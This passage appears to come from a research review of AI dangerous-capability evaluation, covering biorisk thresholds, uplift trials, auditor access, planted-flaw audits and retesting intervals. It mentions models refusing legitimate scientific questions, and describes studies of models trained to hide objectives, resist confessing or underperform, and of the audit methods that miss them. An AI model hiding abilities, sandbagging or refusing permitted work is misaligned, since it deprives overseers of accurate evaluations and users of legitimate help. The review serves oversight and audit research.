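A few incidents also can't show how well warning signs predict trouble. Suppose that three models out of 100 cause an incident, two of them after warning signs. If 20 of the 100 models showed warning signs, 10% of those models would have caused an incident, compared with about 1% of the rest. If 80 showed them, the rates would be 2.5% and 5%, and the signs would be no use as a warning. The three incidents would look the same in both cases, so developers would also have to record how often the signs appear in models that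 never cause an incident.

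## Where do risk thresholds come from?

Even if a test predicts real behaviour well, someone has to decide which result calls for action. Deciding that a model is dangerous usually involves three thresholds: a level of risk that people judge intolerable, a level of capability that indicates this risk, and a test score that indicates this capability. Each needs its own support. The table shows how they might fit together for biological weapons. The 1% figure is invented, but the other two examples resemble ones that researchers have put to experts.

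| Threshold | Example | Where support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable risk | More than a 1% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people | A judgement about values |
| Dangerous capability | The model enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | Expert forecasts of the risk, given the capability |
| Warning score | The model matches a leading team of virologists on a written test | Comparisons with human experts, and trials of whether the model helps people in a laboratory |

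### From a capability to a risk

Experts can estimate how likely an epidemic is, but evidence can't settle how much risk to accept. A complete risk threshold would state both how severe an outcome is and the highest acceptable probability of it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the severity but not the acceptable probability, so two companies could both use it and accept very different levels of risk.

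The main evidence on how AI capabilities change the risk is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under several different assumptions.

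| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Whether that is intolerable depends partly on the models' benefits. The fall to 0.4% implies that a capability that is unacceptable without safeguards can be acceptable with them.

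In the second and third rows, experts oddly gave a slightly higher risk for a good score on a written test than for a model that lets half of non-experts make a dangerous virus. The difference is small, but it suggests they treated the test score as almost equivalent to the capability.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Nobody can check the epidemic forecasts in the same way, but a later survey by the same institute casts doubt on them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters and experts, surveyed after o3 had passed the test, gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. If the earlier conditional forecast had held, the figure should have been nearer 1.5%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict that forecast,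 because the respondents were a different group, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and some may have expected safeguards to work. But it does make 1.5% a weak basis for a threshold. The later forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### What counts as expert level

Developers often use the performance of human experts to choose the score that signals a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, treats expert performance as often the most informative comparison. It requires reports that include this comparison to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the testers recruited them.

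When a threshold is set by the best expert performance, recruiting more experts raises it, even if they are no better on average. The best of *n* experts drawn at random from a field will on average outperform *n*/(*n* + 1) of that field, which is the 67th percentile with two experts and the 83rd with five. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, uses the best attempt on each task as its expert baseline and had at least two experts per task. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was set by the best of five teams of virologists.

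Small groups of experts also make percentiles coarse. With 12 experts, beating one more moves a model up about eight percentiles. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks that require software skills, reports that the number of experts affected some of its percentiles.

Experts' working conditions also affect the baseline. TasteVal's experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field before they started. In another study, described below, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per biology question, so its "expert level" is probably easier to reach.

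A bigger problem is that models have passed these baselines. When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, developers could use the scores to help rule out risk. METR (2026) points out that this no longer works, since models now beat experts on most such benchmarks and o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. These high scores don't establish whether a model can help anyone make a virus.

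### Asking experts what a score means

Another approach is to ask experts to translate scores directly into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this for cyberattacks, using five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The easiest took the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest took 330. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware. They made a first estimate alone, discussed it with the other experts in their group and then revised it.

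The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. But only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes per task, and they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues also excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Malware was only one of six components in their attack scenario, which also included the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

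Extending the method to a whole scenario requires many more expert guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, each of which experts must estimate for five levels of capability. Experts may also err in the same direction at each step. If they overestimate the chance of success by half at each of three steps, the combined estimate will be about 3.4 times too high. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. They also report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

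### Trials of uplift

In uplift trials, researchers randomly give some people access to AI models and compare their success with that of people who have only the internet. In early trials, they scored written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises a RAND study with 45 participants, in which groups with a language model didn't produce significantly better plans for a biological attack than groups without one.

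*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

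| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from AI. Participants with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

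Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. A fivefold uplift looks very unlikely for these novices and these AI models, but a doubling remains possible.

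The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate because Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the real rates were far lower. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend designing a trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example. The size of the trial depends on this threshold. With a starting rate of 6.6%, the standard approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level gives about 53 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, and about 530 for a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a claim of safety requires a test showing that the effect is below the threshold, and that a non-significant difference is not enough.

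Real attackers could do better or worse than these novices. The researchers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. More skilled users might have gained more from the models, though participants who used them heavily were not significantly more successful at the cell task. The models also date from mid-2025, so those of 2026 could help more.

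The trial tested whether test scores predict capability, and in this case they did not. The AI group had access to o3, which had matched the best virology team on the written test, yet only about one in twenty participants completed the core tasks. The tasks did not extend to making influenza, but a result this low is hard to reconcile with a model that enables half of non-experts to make it.

The results can also be compared with experts' forecasts. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%, while generalists with strong forecasting records predicted 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3%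 to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a large outbreak if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast was 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. A developer that treated fivefold uplift as fivefold risk would estimate a much higher risk than these forecasters did.

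### On screen and in the laboratory

Measured uplift depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI, using models about as old as those in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval lies just above the laboratory trial's, which ends at 2.62, but this study measured accuracy on questions, while the laboratory trial measured success at laboratory tasks.

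On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, the novices with AI beat the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Zhang and colleagues couldn't keep participants from knowing which group they were in, and some participants found benchmark questions online. Neither problem seems likely to explain a fourfold difference. A developer with a threshold of "fourfold uplift" would have crossed it according to this study and stayed well below it according to the other, so the threshold has to specify the task.

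No laboratory trial comparable to the one with 153 novices appears to have been published for 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on that trial for its evidence on laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask better questions.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial that the AI company Reflection ran for its model Beam. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, and testers checked the plans for 14 elements that experts considered necessary. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Both limitations weaken that conclusion. A small trial that finds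 no clear difference between two models also can't show that either one adds little to what the internet provides.

### How developers set and apply their thresholds

Developers usually state their thresholds in words. Vaccaro and colleagues cite OpenAI's commitment to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Neither phrase contains a number, so someone has to decide whether an uplift of 1.4 is meaningful.

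For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 partly because its own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They also note that earlier uplift trials were extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. Results from so few people would be poor evidence for a precise estimate, but they may be enough to justify caution.

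OpenAI made its burden of proof more explicit with GPT-6 Astra. It first announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, and later concluded that the model had reached that level. The burden of proof can determine whether a developer acts. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 neither establishes nor excludes a doubling, so a developer that waits for proof would do nothing, while one that follows the "cannot rule out" rule would add safeguards. If the threshold were a fivefold increase, neither would act.

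The two rules also create different incentives. Small trials produce wide intervals and rarely prove anything, so a developer that waits for proof can avoid restrictions by testing badly. Under the other rule, bad testing leads to more restrictions, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasoning behind thresholds in the published safety policies of 12 companies. They graded each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A policy that combined the best practice from any of the companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

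Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. If a company hasn't stated how much risk it would tolerate, outsiders can't check whether its capability thresholds are low enough to keep risk within that limit.

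The grades cover what companies have written, and a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The scale is demanding by design, and scoring involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42, one of the graded companies, write its policy. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about risk tolerance, which holds for all 12 companies.

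Some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors already offer, as Reflection did by comparing Beam with Kimi K3. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but when it is used as a threshold, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. If five successive models each help a novice 20% more than the last, each increase looks modest, but the total increase is about 2.5-fold.

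### Training compute as a threshold

Regulators also use thresholds based on training compute, which require no test of the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define the models it covers. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and it stays the same even if the model refuses questions or hides its abilities.

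Compute is a less direct measure of potential harm than a test score. The expert forecasts and uplift trials don't link either measure to a particular probability of an epidemic. The same compute can also produce different capabilities. Davidson and colleagues' review of elicitation found techniques that improved results on some benchmarks as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations and improved by such a technique could match one trained without it using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. Larger token budgets during use further widen the difference in capabilities.

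Compute works better for deciding which models need careful testing than for triggering safeguards. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing. The threshold could still miss small models trained on specialised biological data.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The case for precaution is largely about timing. METR reports that the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. Safeguards such as the recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably also took months to engineer. A company that starts building safeguards only after a trial shows danger will have to leave a dangerous model unprotected or withdraw it. METR therefore distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when they must work reliably.

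Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that enables a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so people running safety trials should tolerate more false alarms than social scientists normally do. False alarms still do harm. METR mentions models that refuse legitimate scientific questions, which will matter more as the models become more useful to scientists. METR also accepts releasing a model before a full trial if the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this because it can't recall the copies, so the case for an early threshold is stronger there.

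Critics can reply that a number chosen before the evidence arrives is arbitrary and looks more scientific than it is. The forecasts support this objection because they lacked the precision that a threshold of "1% annual risk" implies. The middle half of the forecasters' estimates spanned a 200-fold range, and the specialists closest to the work made the least accurate predictions of the laboratory trial's results. Cohere used a related argument to leave radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks out of its policy, saying that studies of them are methodologically immature.

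However, Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't see what that level is. A written number also makes changes visible. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final policy, released in August, no longer included them. Nobody could have noticed the change if the draft had promised only to avoid severe risks.

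False precision is a good reason to publish the range of estimates and the reasoning alongside a threshold, and to revise the threshold when trial results arrive. It is a weaker reason to delay setting one, because uncertainty can also be a reason for a lower threshold. Stelling and colleagues call for a *safety margin* between the level at which a company acts and the level it considers dangerous, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

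Suppose a developer believes that a score of 80% signals danger. Better elicitation might add 10 points, chance might have lowered the measured score by 4, and updates might add 6 more before the next test. To allow for all three, the developer would need to act at 60%. These figures are invented, and a real developer would have to measure them for its own test and model. The elicitation allowance is the hardest to estimate, since studies have found gains from almost nothing to tens of points. The margin also covers only errors in the score. If 80% was the wrong danger level, as the laboratory trial suggests for the virology test, subtracting 20 points makes the threshold more cautious but no better supported by evidence.

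## Do independence, deeper access and retesting improve results?

A safety margin allows for errors in a test score. Developers and regulators can also try to reduce those errors by changing how tests are run. Policy proposals often call for testers who are independent of the developer, access to more than the public product, enough time to test before release, and repeated tests. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of access in AI testing, but apparently not of independence, time or repetition.

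### What experts agreed on

Much of the support for these practices comes from expert opinion. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent a survey to 92 experts, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Companies should... | Mean rating |
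|---|---|
| commission outside audits of powerful models before deployment | 1.8 |
| keep testing for dangerous capabilities after deployment | 1.7 |
| let independent researchers query deployed models | 1.2 |
| treat significant updates like new models | 1.1 |

In a survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents supported "third-party model audits". But support was high for almost all of the survey's 50 statements, averaging 85.2%, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording contributed to the high agreement. A respondent could support audits without deciding who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see or how long the audit lasts. None of the statements mentioned access to a model's internal workings or a minimum testing time, so the survey doesn't support either.

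The survey also can't show that outside audits find more problems, because respondents only said what companies should do, and nobody compared audited models with unaudited ones. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may have wanted audits mainly to increase public trust. Support didn't come only from outsiders, though. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and their average agreement was higher than that of academics.

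### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and train it further. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results.

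The argument for deeper access is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and may never find a failure that depends on an unusual trigger. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, and can train the model to bring out abilities that don't normally show. Knowing what the developer has already tested also helps the auditor look elsewhere.

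Internal access might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, sample conversations can reveal that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics, but they can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

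*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it works for any type of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows how the system actually behaves. The paper leaves open when auditors need more.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns the general argument into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

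| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without refusal training or safety filters; the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probability of each output token | Internal activity; full control over fine-tuning; direct access to safety filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports; detailed contents of the training data |
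| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Even Level 1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues based the access levels on published literature, company practice, expert discussions and the EU's code of practice. They didn't test whether evaluators find more at one level than at the level below.

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when testers train the model on their own data, and as white-box only if they can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The password-locked models discussed earlier provide good evidence that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. This supports giving testers Level 2 access, but it doesn't show that they also need to read the model's internal activity.

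### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can compare kinds of access directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which teams find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*, a larger study of the same kind. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

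Supporters of deeper access would expect this result, but it comes from four teams and one model. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the single team of testers did slightly better once it could train the models, but it already knew them well by then, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement. A deception detector that used the models' internal activity correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tasks, but it also wrongly flagged harmless models that the opposing team had trained to do odd things, such as overuse double negatives.

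Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

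| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, without the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful tools require more control than an ordinary chat window provides, but not access to the model's internals. They also needed a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to use the same three techniques without the second model, it did no better than with chat alone (34.5–35.0%). A developer who grants access without time or staff to build tools around it may gain very little.

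The five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest quarter of the models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed those false leads. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

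These results come from a small investigator model and a single family of targets, and a more capable investigator might make better use of internal data. As in the studies of hidden abilities, planted behaviours may be easier to uncover than natural ones. The study is much larger than the human contests. But it includes no clean models, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the study can't show how often an auditor using each tool would flag a harmless model.

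*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) did include clean models. Liu and Yang trained 8 models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times, with access only to its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), though a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports concerned real but very small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

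Their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that an AI auditor with a calculation tool did as well with predictions alone as with the weights, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the stroke models take only 25 inputs, so an auditor can vary each one and map the model's behaviour fairly completely. Nobody can do that with a language model that accepts any text, and the difficulty of searching all possible inputs is the main reason for wanting to look inside the model.

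Reasonable evidence supports giving testers fine-tuning access, unfiltered versions of a model and more control over prompts. The case for giving them access to the model's internal activity still rests mostly on what better tools might achieve.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Existing AI tests make it hard to judge the effect of independence because internal and outside testers often have different access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how a company's own teams may have full access while outside researchers often have only black-box access. An internal team may therefore find more because of its access, while outsiders may find more because they looked for different things. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* claims that outside evaluators have more legitimacy and can give a fuller picture than developers may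 get on their own. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on argument and experience.

No published AI study appears to have randomly varied who selects or pays the testers. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the outside firms that audited them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with several hundred plants. Some plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had separate staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

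Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The auditors in both groups were third parties, so being a separate organisation wasn't enough to make them accurate. The same is probably true of AI evaluators. A developer that chooses them, pays them or decides whether to invite them back gives them a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks them to.

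Other parts of the result transfer less well to AI evaluation. The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Gujarat's auditors also measured physical quantities that someone else could remeasure. An AI evaluator who reports that a model can't help make a weapon may be honest but wrong because of weak elicitation, and changing how evaluators are paid wouldn't correct that. The size of the effect also depends on how much misreporting there was to begin with, which nobody has measured for AI evaluators.

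The trial's design would be easy to adapt. Organisers could give several evaluation firms equal time and access to a model with a planted flaw, and decide by lottery whether the developer or a neutral body selects and pays each firm. Comparing how often the two groups report the flaw would show the effect of who selects and pays them.

### Time before release

Outside evaluators often get much less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues include in Level 1. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests alone take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual work take another one to two weeks, and extensive expert testing can take several more.

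The institute runs its slower tests only if the quicker ones reveal something surprising. This saves time, but if a quick test misses a danger, nobody runs the slower one. The institute considers it an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones.

The benefit of an extra week of testing depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If testers have a constant chance of finding a given flaw each day and need *m* days on average, their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

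| Average time needed to find the flaw | Found within 5 days | Found within 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 92% | almost 100% |
| 10 days | 39% | 86% |
| 100 days | 5% | 18% |

Under this simple model, moving from one week to four helps most with flaws of medium difficulty. It adds little for obvious flaws, and most of the very hard ones remain hidden either way. Real testing also requires a fixed amount of setup time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so the first days may be less productive than later ones.

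Nobody appears to have published the data needed to choose between testing periods of 5, 20 and 60 days. Evaluators could easily provide it by recording the day they found each problem. Besides causing delay, a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer half the time. A tester who samples 100 answers would estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, but a tester with access to output probabilities could get it from a single query. This doesn't work for agents on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words and on the responses of other software.

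### When to test again

Companies have based retesting intervals on both compute and time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but changed the other interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These differences suggest that the companies used their own judgement about how large a gap between tests was tolerable, and no published study appears to compare one interval with another.

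Evaluators can check a retesting interval against the pace of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) between tests that are *t* months apart. Assuming a doubling time of four months, the measure would grow 2.8-fold between tests six months apart and 1.7-fold between tests three months apart. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between two tests, testers will detect the crossing half an interval late on average. With a six-month interval, the safety margin therefore has to cover an average delay of three months.

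Progress also comes in jumps. GPT-6 Astra solved about 2.5 times as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as its predecessor. Four leading models came out during the laboratory trial of novices, which took a little over a year, so testing only the newest model every six months would have missed about half of them. These figures support testing every major release rather than testing at fixed intervals.

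A rule that requires testing only at release misses later changes. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting when a developer gives a model new tools, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service, and when outsiders discover better scaffolds or ways around its safeguards. Some elicitation techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could, without changing a released model itself, improve its performance by more than the fourfold increase in compute that triggered a new test. Retesting at regular intervals is a useful backstop because such improvements may accumulate without any single event that prompts a retest.

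Testers who use better tools in a retest also need to repeat the test with the original set-up. Suppose a model scored 30% in January and scores 50% in July with a new scaffold. If it still scores 30% with the old scaffold, the service probably hasn't changed, but users can now get more out of it. If it scores 45% with the old scaffold, most of the increase comes from changes the developer made. The 50% is the better guide to current risk in both cases, but only the repeated test shows whether the increase came mainly from the developer's updates or from better tools.

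## What would a map of this evidence show?

Evidence about how to test AI systems is scattered across papers, preprints and company posts, and its quality varies widely. Researchers in health and international development organise such evidence with a standard tool called an *evidence and gap map*, a table with interventions as rows and outcomes as columns. Each cell lists the studies that measured how that intervention affected that outcome, and an empty cell is a gap.

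### How researchers make a map

Two organisations have published detailed guidance: the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects studies of development programmes.

In *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, Campbell, White, Albers and colleagues (2020) treat the choice of rows and columns as the most important step. The categories have to cover the whole topic without overlapping, so that each intervention has one obvious place. They should be broad, with about 12–15 headings, or four to six if each has subcategories. Map-makers usually consult the people who will use the map. In one suggested exercise, participants write interventions on red cards and outcomes on blue ones, sort the cards into piles and name each pile. Participants often want a category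 for their own intervention, but long lists make a map harder to use and studies harder to classify.

Map-makers decide in advance which populations, interventions, comparisons, outcomes and study designs qualify. They then search several databases, and two people screen the results. A map may require screening 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review, and usually takes 6 to 12 months. Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps*, report that more than 70% of the mapping reviews they had examined included no protocol, a plan written in advance. Without one, readers can't tell whether the map-makers changed their rules after seeing the studies.

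In the online maps of 3ie (2024), grey bubbles represent individual evaluations. Green, amber and red bubbles represent systematic reviews in which 3ie has high, medium or low confidence. Larger bubbles contain more studies. But 3ie doesn't appraise the individual evaluations, because a map can include hundreds of them and appraising each would take two to four hours, according to Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues (2017), in *3ie evidence gap maps*. A large grey bubble may therefore contain mostly weak studies. White and colleagues recommend appraising every study but don't require it.

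A *systematic review* asks a narrower question than a map and combines the findings of the studies that address it. A map usually records what the studies examined and how, but not what they found. It could show that five studies compared human and automated attackers without showing which did better. *Evidence and Gap Maps* (2021) warns that maps send decision-makers to research papers they may lack the time or skill to read. Maps may therefore work best as a step towards reviews and guidelines.

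### How reviewers rate certainty

Many reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in health, uses it to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, but the effect may still be tiny.

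Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low, according to *Core GRADE 4*. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned whether this is appropriate. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five problems:

| Problem | What it means | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study distort its result | Crucible users chose for themselves whether to script their attacks |
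| Imprecision | The data leave a wide range of possible effects | The laboratory trial's estimate of uplift runs from 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Inconsistency | Results differ for no clear reason | Starace found large scaffold effects and METR found none |
| Indirectness | The people, systems or outcomes differ from those of interest | Pollution auditors stand in for AI evaluators |
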